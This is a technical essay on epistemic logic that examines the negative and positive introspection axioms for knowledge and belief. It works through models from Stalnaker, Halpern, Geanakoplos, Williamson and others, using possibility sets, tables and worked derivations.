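Several logics of knowledge and belief accept the first row, including those of Kraus and Lehmann, Moses and Shoham, and Friedman and Halpern. Halpern is most sympathetic to this approach, for the practical reason that it makes situations easy to model. In his version, the cell contains the states consistent with Ann's information, and she believes that the true state lies in a subset of the cell that has probability 1. In the example, α is consistent with her information but has probability zero.

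A person can hold some beliefs while recognising that she does not know them to be true. In the earlier example of the random draw, Ann can be certain that a given number was not drawn while admitting that she does not know this. Moses and Shoham offer another reading of belief, on which Ann believes whatever she knows to follow from some fixed assumption. If she assumes that trains run on time, she may believe that the train has left and still recognise that she does not know it.

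The professor is harder to model, because she would have to believe both that the seminar is on Thursday and that she does not know this. Negative introspection and "knowledge implies belief" together imply that anyone who believes something without knowing it also believes that she does not know it. This suits working assumptions and bets at extreme odds, but not someone who has simply got the day wrong. The Perfect Believer result also still holds, so nobody in these logics ever wrongly thinks she knows.

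### Stalnaker's logic

Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, rejects negative introspection for knowledge. He observes that a person who falsely believes something does not know it, but she could not know that she does not know it unless her beliefs were inconsistent. He takes belief to be subjective certainty, so he keeps the principle that believing something implies believing that one knows it.

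In his logic, knowledge satisfies truth, positive introspection and the two basic principles that come with possibility sets. Belief is consistent, knowledge implies belief, and anyone who believes something believes that she knows it. Ann knows what she believes and what she does not believe (BE ⊆ KBE and ¬BE ⊆ K¬BE). Her access to her beliefs differs from her access to her knowledge because whether she believes something depends only on her own mind, while whether she knows it also depends on the train.

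These axioms make belief definable from knowledge:

BE = ¬K¬KE.

Ann believes E exactly when she does not know that she does not know E. Suppose first that she believes E. Then she believes that she knows E, so by consistency she does not believe that she does not know E. Since knowledge implies belief, she does not know that she does not know E. Now suppose she does not believe E. Then she knows that she does not believe E. Not believing E entails not knowing E, so by monotonicity she knows that she does not know E.

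The event ¬K¬KE, which truth and negative introspection made equal to KE in Aumann's derivation, is here the event that Ann believes E. Negative introspection fails for E where Ann does not know E and does not know that she doesn't. By the equation, those are exactly the states where she believes E without knowing it. The axiom still holds for everything she does not believe. For example, if she has no opinion about whether the train has left, she knows that she does not know.

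The second row of the table is a small model of this logic. At β Ann knows that the train has left. At α she does not know it, but as far as she knows she might be at β, where she would know it, so she cannot tell that she lacks the knowledge.

Belief in this logic obeys exactly KD45. Knowledge obeys S4.2, which adds the axiom ¬K¬KE ⊆ K¬K¬E to truth and positive introspection. Replacing ¬K¬K with B turns this axiom into BE ⊆ ¬B¬E, which means that a person who believes E does not also believe ¬E.

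A true belief need not be knowledge here. Aucher illustrates this with an example from Edmund Gettier. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. We can represent this with three states. In state 1 Jones has no Ford and Brown is in Barcelona, in state 2 Jones has no Ford and Brown is elsewhere, and in state 3 Jones owns a Ford. In states 1 and 2, for all Smith knows, any of the three could be the actual state. In state 3, he knows that the actual state is 3. By the equation for belief, he is certain in all three states that the actual state is 3.

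At state 1 he therefore believes {1, 3}, the event that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, and this belief is true. He does not know it, because he cannot rule out state 2, and he does not know that he does not know it. So negative introspection can fail for true beliefs as well as false ones.

Lenzen thought the logic of knowledge should be at least as strong as S4.2 and no stronger than S4.4. S4.4 restores negative introspection for truths, so if E is true and Ann does not know it, she knows that she does not know it. In Stalnaker's logic, Ann knows that she does not know E exactly when she does not believe E. The extra axiom therefore means that all her true beliefs are knowledge. How much negative introspection we can keep depends on how much we think knowledge requires beyond true belief.

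### What happens without positive introspection

Without negative introspection, Aumann's derivation no longer yields positive introspection for knowledge, so Stalnaker has to assume it, though he does so only provisionally. In *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, Klein, Roy and Gratzl ask what happens to belief if we drop that assumption too. The answer depends on which part of the logic we treat as basic.

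If we keep Stalnaker's principles connecting knowledge and belief, belief still obeys KD45, and belief in E still equals ¬K¬KE. Ann can know something without knowing that she knows it, but she still has full introspection of her beliefs because the axioms directly include it.

The result is very different if we keep only truth, the axiom that makes belief consistent, and the definition BE = ¬K¬KE. Suppose there are four states, and Ann's knowledge leaves open states 1, 2 and 3 at state 1; states 2 and 4 at state 2; states 3 and 4 at state 3; and only state 4 at state 4. The definition means that she believes E when her knowledge leaves open some state at which she would know E. At state 1 she believes {2, 4}, because she would know it at state 2, and she believes {3, 4}, because she would know it at state 3. But she does not believe their overlap, {4}, because she would not know it at state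 1, 2 or 3.

Her introspection also fails at state 1. She believes {4} at states 2, 3 and 4. At state 2 she would know that she is in one of those states, so at state 1 she believes that she believes {4}, although she does not believe {4} there.

She still has no omissive Moorean beliefs. To believe "E, but I do not believe E", she would need to leave open a state at which she knew this conjunction, and therefore knew E. By truth, she would leave that state open when she was in it, so by the definition of belief she would also believe E there. The second half of the conjunction would then be false at a state where she was supposed to know it.

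This attitude is hard to recognise as belief. Klein, Roy and Gratzl describe a company that will hire two of n qualified candidates. In their logic, someone can believe of each candidate that she will be hired. But the candidates' probabilities of being hired add up to two, so at least one candidate has a probability of no more than 2/n, which is 2 per cent if there are a hundred candidates. No probability threshold above zero fits every case the logic allows. Stalnaker's equation is therefore a good account of certainty when his other principles support it, but a poor definition of belief by itself.

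### Evidence in hand and evidence out there

Bjorndahl and Özgün think the principles connecting knowledge and belief are attractive only because "know" shifts its meaning between them. If you measure your height as 5 feet 10 inches, give or take an inch, you know you are not over 6 feet tall, because the measurement rules it out. If knowledge is what your present evidence guarantees, it should imply belief. But Ann can be certain of something without being certain that her present evidence guarantees it. They suggest she should instead be certain that such evidence exists, even if she does not have it yet.

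One proposal replaces "she believes that she knows E" with "she believes that E is knowable", so that S5 can still hold for knowledge and KD45 for belief.

The states α and β illustrate the change. Suppose that if the train has left, Ann could prove it by telephoning a passenger on board, but that if it hasn't left, nothing she could find out would prove that it had. Before she calls, her knowledge leaves both states open, as in the first row of the table. The event that the train's departure is knowable is {β}. She believes this event at both states, so the revised principle holds, but at α her belief is false. In effect, the second row's K now represents what she could come to know.

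This explains the professor better than the first row did, since she can wrongly believe that there is proof of a Thursday seminar. But the Perfect Believer result still applies to evidence in hand. Bjorndahl and Özgün acknowledge that they assume a person cannot be mistaken about what evidence she has or what it entails, and they leave models without that assumption to other work. Their account therefore doesn't cover someone who misremembers having checked the timetable.

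### Halpern's restriction

Halpern asks whether we can keep both negative introspection and the feeling of knowledge by weakening "knowledge implies belief". He points out that Lenzen's arguments for that principle all concern statements about the world, such as "the train has left". The collapse comes from applying it to a statement about Ann's knowledge, "Ann does not know the train has left". Someone who thinks of knowledge as justified true belief might accept the principle for every statement, but Halpern replies that it's unclear what would justify a belief about one's own ignorance. He therefore restricts the principle to statements that mention neither knowledge nor belief.

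To get a model, he keeps the states in the first row and changes how we evaluate beliefs about knowledge. Inside a belief, K ranges over only the states that Ann's beliefs leave open. She believes that the state is β, and when K ranges over β alone, she knows that the train has left, so she believes that she knows it. Outside a belief, K still ranges over both states, so she also knows that she does not know it.

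As a result, B is no longer an operator on events. In the two-state model, "Ann knows that the train has left" and "the train has left and has not left" are the same event, because both are false at every state, but Ann believes only the first.

We can avoid this by adding a third state, γ, at which the train has left and Ann knows it. Suppose her knowledge partition has the cells {α, β} and {γ}, and at every state she believes the state is γ. For events about the train, knowledge implies belief. But {α, β} is the event that she does not know the train has left, and at α she knows this event without believing it.

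Negative introspection holds in this model, but Ann "knows" that she does not know while firmly believing that she does. Such knowledge would not make her check the timetable. Aucher finds the restriction rather ad hoc and prefers to give up negative introspection.

Voorbraak goes further and allows knowledge without belief even for facts about the world, as in the third row of the table. His "objective knowledge" applies to anything that processes information, including thermostats and television sets. It makes sense to say that a thermostat carries information without believing it. Halpern thinks that no single notion of knowledge is right for every application, and that S5 has proved useful in game theory and distributed computing. This seems a fair defence of S5 as a description of the information available to an agent, but not as a description of what people realise about their own ignorance.

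### Doxastic arrogance

Wiśniewski shows that we can reach a similar paradox without negative introspection or truth. In their place he uses a principle about falsehoods:

¬E ⊆ K¬KE.

If E is false, Ann knows that she does not know it. Knowledge implies belief, so she also believes that she does not know it, and by consistency she does not believe that she knows it. Therefore

BKE ⊆ E.

Whatever Ann believes she knows is true. Wiśniewski calls this the Doxastic Arrogance Paradox, and points out that it would let someone prove Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about sums of prime numbers, from the premise that they believe they know it.

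If certainty also feels like knowledge, belief again collapses into knowledge. We then have BE ⊆ BKE ⊆ E, so all Ann's beliefs are true, including her beliefs that she knows things. Whenever she believes E, she also believes that she knows E, and since that belief is true, she knows E.

Wiśniewski is right that rejecting negative introspection may not solve the problem. But given truth, his principle is negative introspection restricted to false events. Ann does not know any false event, so negative introspection implies that she knows she does not know it. Anyone who accepts truth and rejects his principle must therefore reject negative introspection too.

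The result strengthens the case against the axiom because it shows that part of the axiom is enough to cause problems. The professor's mistake about Thursday falls under that part.

For Stalnaker, there is no difference between the two principles. Apply the new one to the event KE:

¬KE ⊆ K¬KKE.

With truth and positive introspection, KKE is the same event as KE, so the new principle is negative introspection. It is a separate option only for those who give up positive introspection or truth.

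Van der Hoek's collapse needs all its premises, and Wiśniewski leaves open whether the collapse from his own principle does too. The four models in the table show that it does. In each model one premise fails and the other three hold, but Ann still has a false belief, so no three of the premises are enough. The new principle is the premise that fails in the second row. It holds in the other rows because truth and negative introspection hold there.

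He also derives the paradox from other principles, such as that if E is true, Ann does not believe that she does not believe E. These principles have less bearing on negative introspection for knowledge. This example is not a theorem of KD45, and it fails for anyone who is undecided about a truth and notices that she is undecided.

Wiśniewski also concludes from the paradox that rejecting his principle leaves room for knowledge of things that are not true, which some philosophers of science would welcome. The principle is equivalent to ¬K¬KE ⊆ E, which says that if it is possible, for all Ann knows, that she knows E, then E is true. The second row of the table shows that one can reject the principle without allowing knowledge of things that are not true. At α, everything Ann knows is true, yet it is possible, for all she knows, that she knows the train has left, although it has not.

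## A scientist who misses an absent signal: truth without negative introspection

Negative introspection failed for the professor because she had a false belief about the seminar, but it can also fail for someone with no false beliefs. Geanakoplos (2021) gives an example with two states in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, written in 1989. In state a the ozone layer is disintegrating, and in state b it is intact. A disintegrating layer emits gamma rays, which surprise the scientists and lead them to investigate and work out the cause. An intact layer emits none, and nobody notices their absence because nobody has thought of looking for them.

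Let Ann be one of the scientists. At a she knows that the layer is disintegrating, and at b she has no idea whether it is:

P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {a, b}.

With two states there are only four events to check:

| E | KE | K¬KE | KKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | Ω | ∅ |
| {a} | {a} | ∅ | {a} |
| {b} | ∅ | Ω | ∅ |
| Ω | Ω | ∅ | Ω |

Truth holds because each state belongs to its own possibility set. Positive introspection holds because KE and KKE are the same in every row. Negative introspection fails for {a}, the event that the layer is disintegrating. Ann does not know this event only at b, so ¬K{a} is {b}. But she never knows {b}, so K¬K{a} is empty, and at b she does not know that she does not know {a}.

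Aumann's derivation fails at its complement step, because ¬K¬K{a} is Ω while K{a} is only {a}. Positive introspection still holds, because it requires only that every possibility set be self-evident, Geanakoplos's term for an event that cannot occur without Ann knowing it. The event {a} is self-evident because Ann knows the layer is disintegrating whenever it is. Given truth, negative introspection is therefore sufficient but not necessary for positive introspection.

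The possibility sets have the same shape as in the model of Stalnaker's logic, where Ann wrongly thought that the train had left. In that model, if she did not know that she did not know something, she was certain of it. Here she is undecided at b. Stalnaker's equation does not apply to her, because he assumes that people who do not believe something know that they do not believe it. At b, Ann does not believe that the layer is disintegrating, but she does not know that she does not believe it.

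### Learning from silence

The standard reply is that Ann has overlooked evidence. If she understood how her signals work, she would reason at b that a disintegrating layer would have produced gamma rays and that, since she has seen none, the layer is intact. Sherlock Holmes reasons this way when he draws a conclusion from a dog not barking in the night.

Geanakoplos's general correction replaces P(ω) with the set of all states at which Ann would have the same possibility set as at ω. These new sets always form a partition. In the ozone example, P(a) and P(b) differ, so the cells are {a} and {b}, and Ann always knows the condition of the layer. The correction assumes that she knows P. Whether she does is the one-person version of the dispute over whether people know their own partitions.

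Geanakoplos agrees that a perfect reasoner would make this inference. He presents his model as a description of errors, and says that most people are more like Dr Watson than Holmes. On this view, the example shows how real people can err, but not that negative introspection is a bad axiom for ideal reasoners.

But the two-state model also makes the axiom look more demanding than it needs to be. Since ¬K{a} is the event {b}, Ann cannot notice her ignorance without learning that the layer is intact. A real scientist could notice that she doesn't know whether the ozone layer is disintegrating and learn nothing about the atmosphere.

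In a third state, a′, the layer is disintegrating and emits gamma rays, but the instruments miss them. If Ann ignores silence, then P(a) = {a}, and at both a′ and b she regards all three states as possible. Negative introspection still fails, because at a′ and b she does not know that she does not know the layer is disintegrating. If she takes silence into account, the cells become {a} and {a′, b}. At a′ and b she then realises that she has detected nothing and so does not know the layer is disintegrating, but she still cannot tell whether it is intact. How much she can learn from silence depends on how reliably her instruments would have detected the signal.

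### Forgetting and avoiding bad news

Geanakoplos offers several other readings of the same two possibility sets. In one, Ann remembers striking events but forgets occasions when nothing interesting happened. If she is sure that she would have remembered gamma rays, having no memory of them is evidence that there were none, and the standard reply applies. If she sometimes forgets striking events too, we need a state like a′, at which there were gamma rays and she has forgotten them. She can then notice that she has no memory of gamma rays, but she can't be sure from this whether there were any.

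In another reading, a is the state in which Ann's favourite horse is winning and b the state in which it is losing, and she cannot face the bad news. A longer example of Geanakoplos's shows how this works with two reports, each of which can be good (G) or bad (B). Ann remembers good reports and disregards bad ones:

| Reports | States she regards as possible |
|---|---|
| GG | GG |
| GB | GG, GB |
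| BG | GG, BG |
| BB | GG, GB, BG, BB |

Truth and positive introspection hold again. Let E be the event that the first report was good. Ann knows E at GG and GB, where it is true. She does not know E at BG or BB, but she considers GG possible at both, so she does not know that she does not know E. Her four possibility sets are all different, so the correction would let her work out both reports.

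She wants to avoid exactly this. If she admitted to herself that she did not know the first report was good, she could infer that it was bad. To stay ignorant of the bad news, she therefore has to remain unaware that she does not know the report was good. The standard reply is right that she could work out the truth, but it gives her no reason to want to.

### Knowledge by proof

The standard reply is weakest when knowledge comes from proofs. A mathematician who proves a conjecture knows that it is true. If she finds no proof, she cannot conclude from this alone that the conjecture is false, because it may be true and have a proof that nobody has found, or no proof at all. To conclude that it is false, she would have to know that she would have found a proof if it were true.

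The state a′ now represents a conjecture that is true but unproved. Adding it corrects the mistaken inference. It also seems to restore negative introspection if the mathematician can tell whether she has a proof, as she usually can. But if all her knowledge has to come from proofs, she can know that she has no proof of the conjecture only by proving that she has none. Geanakoplos reports the economist Hyun Song Shin's suggestion that someone who knows things only by deducing them from axioms need satisfy only truth and positive introspection.

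In an extreme case from arithmetic, Ann knows exactly the sentences that follow from the usual axioms, and "Ann knows φ" is translated as the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof." The axioms are true, so she knows only truths. If φ has a proof, a routine calculation can check it, so arithmetic also proves that φ has a proof, and positive introspection holds.

Negative introspection fails for every sentence Ann does not know. Anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms, so a proof that some sentence has no proof would also prove that the axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Ann therefore never knows that she does not know a sentence, and this is not an error she could correct by paying more attention to her signals.

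### Hintikka's objection

Hintikka rejected negative introspection because of a consequence that takes two steps to derive. Truth, applied to ¬E, gives K¬E ⊆ ¬E, and taking complements gives E ⊆ ¬K¬E. This means that Ann never rules out anything true. Negative introspection, also applied to ¬E, gives ¬K¬E ⊆ K¬K¬E. Together they give

E ⊆ K¬K¬E.

If E is true, Ann knows that she cannot rule it out. Swapping E and ¬E turns this principle into the one about falsehoods from which Wiśniewski derived his paradox, so it is equivalent to ¬K¬KE ⊆ E.

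According to Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada's *Introspection as an Action in Relational Models* (2019), Hintikka objected that a person could then discover, by reflection alone, the truth of anything compatible with her knowledge. In the ozone example, Ann cannot exclude a when she is at b, and at a she would know that the layer is disintegrating. So at b, for all she knows, she knows that it is disintegrating. By the principle, this uncertainty about her own knowledge would imply that the layer is disintegrating, although at b it is intact.

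A defender of the axiom can answer that someone who satisfies it has no such gaps. For her, ¬K¬KE is the same event as KE, so if it is consistent with what she knows that she knows E, then she does know E. She therefore learns nothing new about the atmosphere by reflecting. This answer seems correct, but it shows only that the principle is harmless for people whose access to their own knowledge is already perfect. Hintikka's objection still counts against assuming that people have such access.

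Arló-Costa quotes Hintikka's own explanation in *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*, a review of the book of the same title. It fits the ozone example closely. Hintikka argues that nothing I know excludes my having known more than I do, but that this extra knowledge might rule out things that are still possible for me. At b, Ann can't exclude a, where she would know more, and what she would know at a excludes b. So b is not possible at a, even though a is possible at b.

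Whether Hintikka's premise is acceptable depends on whether states are partial or complete descriptions. Arló-Costa points out that Hintikka used partial descriptions, which can leave questions open. If a description need not mention what Ann does not know, it is easy to accept that she cannot exclude knowing more. The premise is more contentious with complete states, because someone who knows exactly what she does not know can exclude every state in which she knows more. For complete states, then, the premise comes close to denying negative introspection.

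### The same experience in both states

San's *KK, Knowledge, Knowability* reports that epistemologists almost unanimously reject negative introspection, even those who accept positive introspection. One influential argument against it uses a sceptical scenario. In the good case Ann perceives the world normally, and in the bad case she is a brain in a vat with deceptive experiences. Opponents of scepticism hold that in the good case she knows she is not a brain in a vat. In the bad case she does not know which case she is in. The good case therefore has a possibility set like that of state a, and the bad case has one like that of state b.

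Suppose that in the bad case Ann knew that she did not know she was in the good case. If she also accepted the anti-sceptical view, she would know that anyone in the good case knows they are in it, so she could infer that she was in the bad case. But the bad case is bad partly because she cannot find out that she is in it. So in the bad case, she does not know that she does not know she is in the good case.

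The standard reply does not help here, because no signal is missing. Ann has the same experiences in both cases, so she cannot infer from any difference between them that she is in a vat. A critic could restore the partition by insisting that people with the same experiences always have the same knowledge. But then the sceptic would be right, because Ann would not know in either case that she was not in a vat. The argument against negative introspection is therefore only as strong as the anti-sceptical view it relies on.

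### Could Ann have known that she did not know?

A more modest principle is that whenever Ann does not know something, she *could* have known that she did not know it. The standard reply makes roughly this claim about the ozone layer. San proves that this principle entails both introspection axioms in full when combined with the equally modest principle that whenever Ann knows something, she could have known that she knew it.

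The proof is shorter if we assume full positive introspection, which Ann has in the ozone example. We also need truth and monotonicity, and all the principles must hold in every possible situation. We write LE for ¬K¬E, the event that she cannot rule E out, and F for the event that E is true but she does not know LE.

If F is true, Ann cannot rule it out, so LF is true. LF is a fact about something she does not know, namely ¬F, so by the modest principle there is a possible situation in which she knows LF. Since F entails E, she also knows LE in that situation, and by positive introspection she knows that she knows it. But LF is true there, so she cannot rule out F, and F entails that she does not know LE. So she knows that she knows LE and cannot rule out that she doesn't know it, which is a contradiction.

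F is therefore impossible, and Ann knows LE whenever E is true. This is Hintikka's principle, E ⊆ K¬K¬E, which together with truth and positive introspection gives negative introspection. Noticing her ignorance would change what Ann is ignorant of. San compares this difficulty to the Church–Fitch theorem, which shows that if every truth could be known, every truth would be known. The standard reply can still be right about gamma rays, but it does not extend to everything Ann does not know.

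### Unawareness

People also fail to know things that have never occurred to them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe someone who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he has planned. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know. Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini accordingly defined being unaware of E as not knowing E and not knowing that one does not know it:

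UE = ¬KE ∩ ¬K¬KE.

If an agent satisfies negative introspection, UE is empty for every event E, so the agent is never unaware of anything in this sense. The ozone model looks more promising because U{a} = {b}, so Ann is unaware of the layer's disintegration exactly when the layer is intact.

Dekel and colleagues argue that this is not really unawareness. Someone who has never thought of the ozone layer could hardly be aware that she had never thought of it, but Ann is aware of her own unawareness. She is unaware of {a} only at b, so U{a} is the event {b}. She does not know {b}, but the table above shows that she always knows that she does not know it, so she is aware of {b}.

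They go on to prove that no model with possibility sets avoids the problem. They allow U to be any operator that meets three conditions. If Ann is unaware of E, she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. She never knows that she is unaware of a particular event. And if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it, so UE ⊆ UUE. Applying the first of these conditions to the event UE gives

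UE ⊆ UUE ⊆ ¬K¬KUE.

Since she never knows UE, the event ¬KUE is Ω, so UE is a subset of ¬KΩ. But in a model with possibility sets she always knows Ω, so ¬KΩ is empty. UE is therefore empty too, which means she is never unaware of anything.

*Unawareness of Theorems* (Galanis 2011) suggests a better description of such cases. In Galanis's discussion of the silent dog, Watson is aware that there might have been an intruder, but he lacks the thought that the dog did not bark, and with it the theorem that no barking means no intruder. Similarly, the ozone scientists can wonder whether the layer is disintegrating, but it does not occur to them that it would emit gamma rays if it were. The two-state model represents the effect of this oversight but not the thought they lack.

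### When the full axiom returns

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several sets of states with different vocabularies to represent a thought that Ann lacks. We can adapt the ozone example by adding a state o, whose description has no words for the ozone layer. Ann's possibility set is still {a} at a, but it is {o} at b and at o. At b she does not wonder whether the layer is disintegrating, because the question cannot be expressed in the vocabulary of o, the only state she regards as possible.

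The negation of an event now contains only those states that can express the event and at which it is false. So ¬{a} is {b}, and o belongs to neither {a} nor its negation. The two models agree until the last line of the following comparison, where E is {a}:

| Event | Original model | Model with o |
|---|---|---|
| KE | {a} | {a} |
| ¬KE | {b} | {b} |
| K¬KE | ∅ | ∅ |
| ¬K¬KE | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| K¬K¬KE | {a, b} | {a} |

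In the original model, Ann knows at b that she does not know that she does not know E. In the new model she does not know this at b, because {o} is not a subset of {a, b}. Her lack of knowledge now continues at every level, as one would expect of someone who has never thought of the question. The impossibility proof does not apply to her because at b she does not even know that the layer is either disintegrating or not.

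Heifetz and colleagues prove that knowledge in their models obeys truth, positive introspection and a weakened form of negative introspection:

¬KE ∩ ¬K¬KE ⊆ ¬K¬K¬KE.

One axiom is that if Ann does not know E and does not know that she does not know it, then she does not know this second fact either. The original ozone model violates even this axiom at b.

The full negative introspection axiom still holds for every event Ann is aware of, so if she is aware of E but does not know it, she knows that she does not know it. If we define awareness as the negation of UE, this is true by definition, because being aware of E then means either knowing E or knowing that one does not. It is informative when we define awareness separately. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, defines a person as aware of E when every state she regards as possible can express E, and reports a proof that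 the two definitions agree.

Aumann's derivation then still works, although negative introspection is no longer fully general, because it needs the axiom only for events Ann is aware of. If Ann knows E, she is aware of it, and in these models she also knows that she is aware of it. By truth, she does not know that she does not know E, and since she is aware of this event too, she knows this by the restored axiom. So at every state she regards as possible, she is aware of E and does not know that she does not know it, and by the same axiom she knows E there. She therefore knows that she knows E.

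### An agent who might have been told more

Sierra Miranda and Studer's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) presents another logic with positive but not negative introspection. Its agents may or may not know how the others plan to act. Each state includes a plan for every agent, the moves so far, and a list of who has been informed of whose plan. The list also covers knowledge about others' knowledge, such as whether Ann knows that Bob knows her plan.

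Ann considers another state possible if it agrees with her observations and with the plans she has been informed of, and if its list includes everything she has been told. The list may also include more than she has been told, so she never rules out having been better informed than she is. This produces the asymmetry that Hintikka described.

For example, suppose Bob plans to turn left rather than right. Nobody has told Ann his plan, so she does not know that he will turn left. But she regards as possible a state in which somebody has told her, and there she would know. She therefore does not know that she does not know. Positive introspection holds at every state, because Ann has been told at least as much in any state she regards as possible as in the state she is in.

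Truth needs two further conditions. What the list records about who knows whose plan must be correct, and the moves so far must fit the plans Ann knows. If we keep only the states that meet both conditions, negative introspection still fails in the example with Bob.

Negative introspection returns when all the agents' plans are common knowledge, because Ann's list is then complete and she cannot consider it possible that she is better informed. A less drastic remedy would be to require the lists to match exactly on what Ann has been told. She would then know which plans she has not been told, without learning the plans themselves. The failure therefore comes from a modelling choice, which is strange if Ann can tell whether anyone has informed her of Bob's plan.

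By the same logic, a person can learn from silence only if she knows when she would have heard something. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Bob sees that Ann has a 1 and that a third player has a 2. His plan is to tell Ann if she has no 1, and otherwise to tell the third player about the 2. When he speaks to the third player, Ann can infer that she has a 1, but only if she knows his plan. Otherwise, for all she knows, he would have given the same hint whatever card she held.

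## An observer with inexact sight: truth with neither introspection axiom

Ann looks at a distant tree and judges its height in whole metres. She can be off by one metre in either direction, so if the tree is n metres tall, she cannot rule out the heights next to n:

P(n) = {n − 1, n, n + 1}.

The shortest possible tree is 1 metre tall, and there P(1) = {1, 2}. The possibility sets overlap without being equal, so they do not form a partition. Let E be {4, 5, 6}, the event that the tree is between 4 and 6 metres tall:

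| Event | Heights at which it holds |
|---|---|
| E | 4, 5, 6 |
| KE | 5 |
| KKE | None |
| ¬KE | All except 5 |
| K¬KE | All except 4, 5 and 6 |
| ¬K¬E | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| K¬K¬E | 4, 5, 6 |

Truth holds because n is always in P(n). Positive introspection fails at 5. Ann knows E there, but for all she knows the tree is 4 metres tall, in which case she would not know E, because she could not rule out 3. Negative introspection fails at 4. She does not know E there, but for all she knows the tree is 5 metres tall, in which case she would know E.

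The last row shows that E ⊆ K¬K¬E, the principle Hintikka objected to, still holds for this event. It holds for every event, because if Ann cannot rule out height m when the height is n, she cannot rule out n when the height is m. So if E is true at n, then at every height she regards as possible she would be unable to rule out n, and therefore E. But truth and this principle together do not imply positive introspection. Bonnay and Égré (2006), in *A Non-Standard Semantics for Inexact Knowledge with Introspection*, cite Timothy Williamson's proof that the logic of models with a fixed margin contains only truth, this principle and whatever follows from using possibility sets.

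The principle does limit where negative introspection can fail. Its equivalent form, ¬K¬KE ⊆ E, means that if Ann does not know E and does not know that she does not know it, then E is true. Unlike the professor, who overlooked her ignorance of a falsehood, Ann overlooks only her ignorance of truths.

### The margin-for-error argument

We chose Ann's possibility sets, so the model cannot show by itself that real people lack positive introspection. Williamson argued for that in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), from premises about an observer called Mr Magoo, who is looking at a tree 666 inches tall. With Ann and a tree of 5 metres, the premises are:

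1. Ann can see that the tree is not 20 metres tall.
2. For every n, she knows that if the tree is n metres tall, she does not know that it is not n + 1 metres tall. She knows this by reflecting on her eyesight.
3. She knows whatever follows from what she knows.
4. What she knows is true.
5. If she knows something, she knows that she knows it.

By premises 1 and 5, Ann knows that she knows the tree is not 20 metres tall. By premise 2, she knows that if she knows it is not 20 metres tall, then it is not 19 metres tall. So by premise 3, she knows that it is not 19 metres tall. She knows in the same way that it is not 18 metres tall, then not 17, and after fifteen rounds she knows that it is not 5 metres tall. But it is 5 metres tall, which contradicts premise 4. Williamson keeps the first four premises and rejects the fifth.

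The first four premises all hold in the height model, but the reasoning fails after thirteen rounds, which take Ann from 20 to 7. When the tree is 5 metres tall, she knows that it is not 7 metres tall. But she does not know that she knows this, because for all she knows the tree is 6 metres tall, and in that case she could not rule out 7. Each further "she knows that" requires another metre between the true height and the height she has ruled out.

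Bonnay and Égré compare the argument to the sorites, the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. They point out that negative introspection leads to the same problem. If the tree were 19 metres tall, Ann would not know that it was not 20, and by negative introspection she would know that she did not know. What she knows at 19 must also be true at 18, because she cannot tell the two heights apart. So at 18 she would not know that the tree was not 20 metres tall either. Repeating this reasoning for each lower height implies that she would not know it at 5, which contradicts premise 1.

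Most critics attack the margin for error in premise 2. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, describes the same pattern in the debate over Williamson's wider argument that people are not always in a position to know their own mental states. Williamson derives the margin from safety, the requirement that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. His critics reply that the derivation needs either an implausible version of safety or further assumptions as suspect as those of the sorites paradox.

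If Williamson is right, a person can know something even when, on her own evidence, she probably does not know it. Suppose all heights up to some limit are equally likely beforehand. At 5, Ann's evidence leaves three heights open, and she knows E at only one of them, so the probability on her evidence that she knows E is one third. If she judged in centimetres with a margin of 100, the probability would be 1/201. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) shows that this probability can be as close to zero as we like. This could not happen when Ann's information about the die came from a partition, because she had the same beliefs at every state she regarded as possible.

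### Running the derivation backwards

Aumann derives positive introspection from truth and negative introspection, so anyone who accepts truth and rejects positive introspection must reject negative introspection too. A modeller persuaded by Williamson cannot just delete positive introspection from the axioms of S5, because the remaining axioms imply it.

The inference needs only truth about Ann's own ignorance and, like the derivation, the replacement of equivalents. Someone who represents knowledge with sentences could therefore avoid the conclusion by giving up replacement.

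The inference concerns the axioms as general claims, so it does not show that both fail at the same state. If the tree is 1 metre tall, Ann knows {1, 2} but does not know that she knows it, because the height might be 2, where she could not rule out 3. Yet negative introspection holds at 1 for every event. Any event she does not know at 1 is false at 1 or at 2, and she can rule out neither height at either state, so she does not know the event at either. Negative introspection fails at 2, where she does not know {1, 2} but cannot rule out being at 1, where she would know it. When knowledge comes from possibility sets and satisfies truth, a failure of positive introspection guarantees a failure of negative introspection at some state the person considers possible, which may not be the state she is in.

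The inference fails for belief, because people can wrongly think that they do not believe something. A critic of positive introspection can keep negative introspection for belief only if they allow for such mistakes. Otherwise they have to give up both axioms, as with knowledge.

Few philosophers will mind dropping negative introspection as an axiom for knowledge, along with positive introspection. The loss matters more to economists and computer scientists who use partitions, because they must give up both axioms to model an observer with inexact sight.

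### Knowing by looking

Sharon and Spectre (2008), in *Mr. Magoo's Mistake*, argue that premise 2 is ambiguous. It cannot apply to all knowledge of heights, because someone who measures a tree can know that it is 5 metres tall and not 6. Ann knows from reflecting on her eyesight that if she can tell *by looking* that the tree is not 20 metres tall, then it is not 19. But she then knows that it is not 19 partly by inference, so the premise does not apply to that knowledge and the chain stops after one round. Sharon and Spectre consider extending the premise to whatever she knows by looking or by reflecting on what she sees, but they find this version ad hoc and no better supported than positive introspection.

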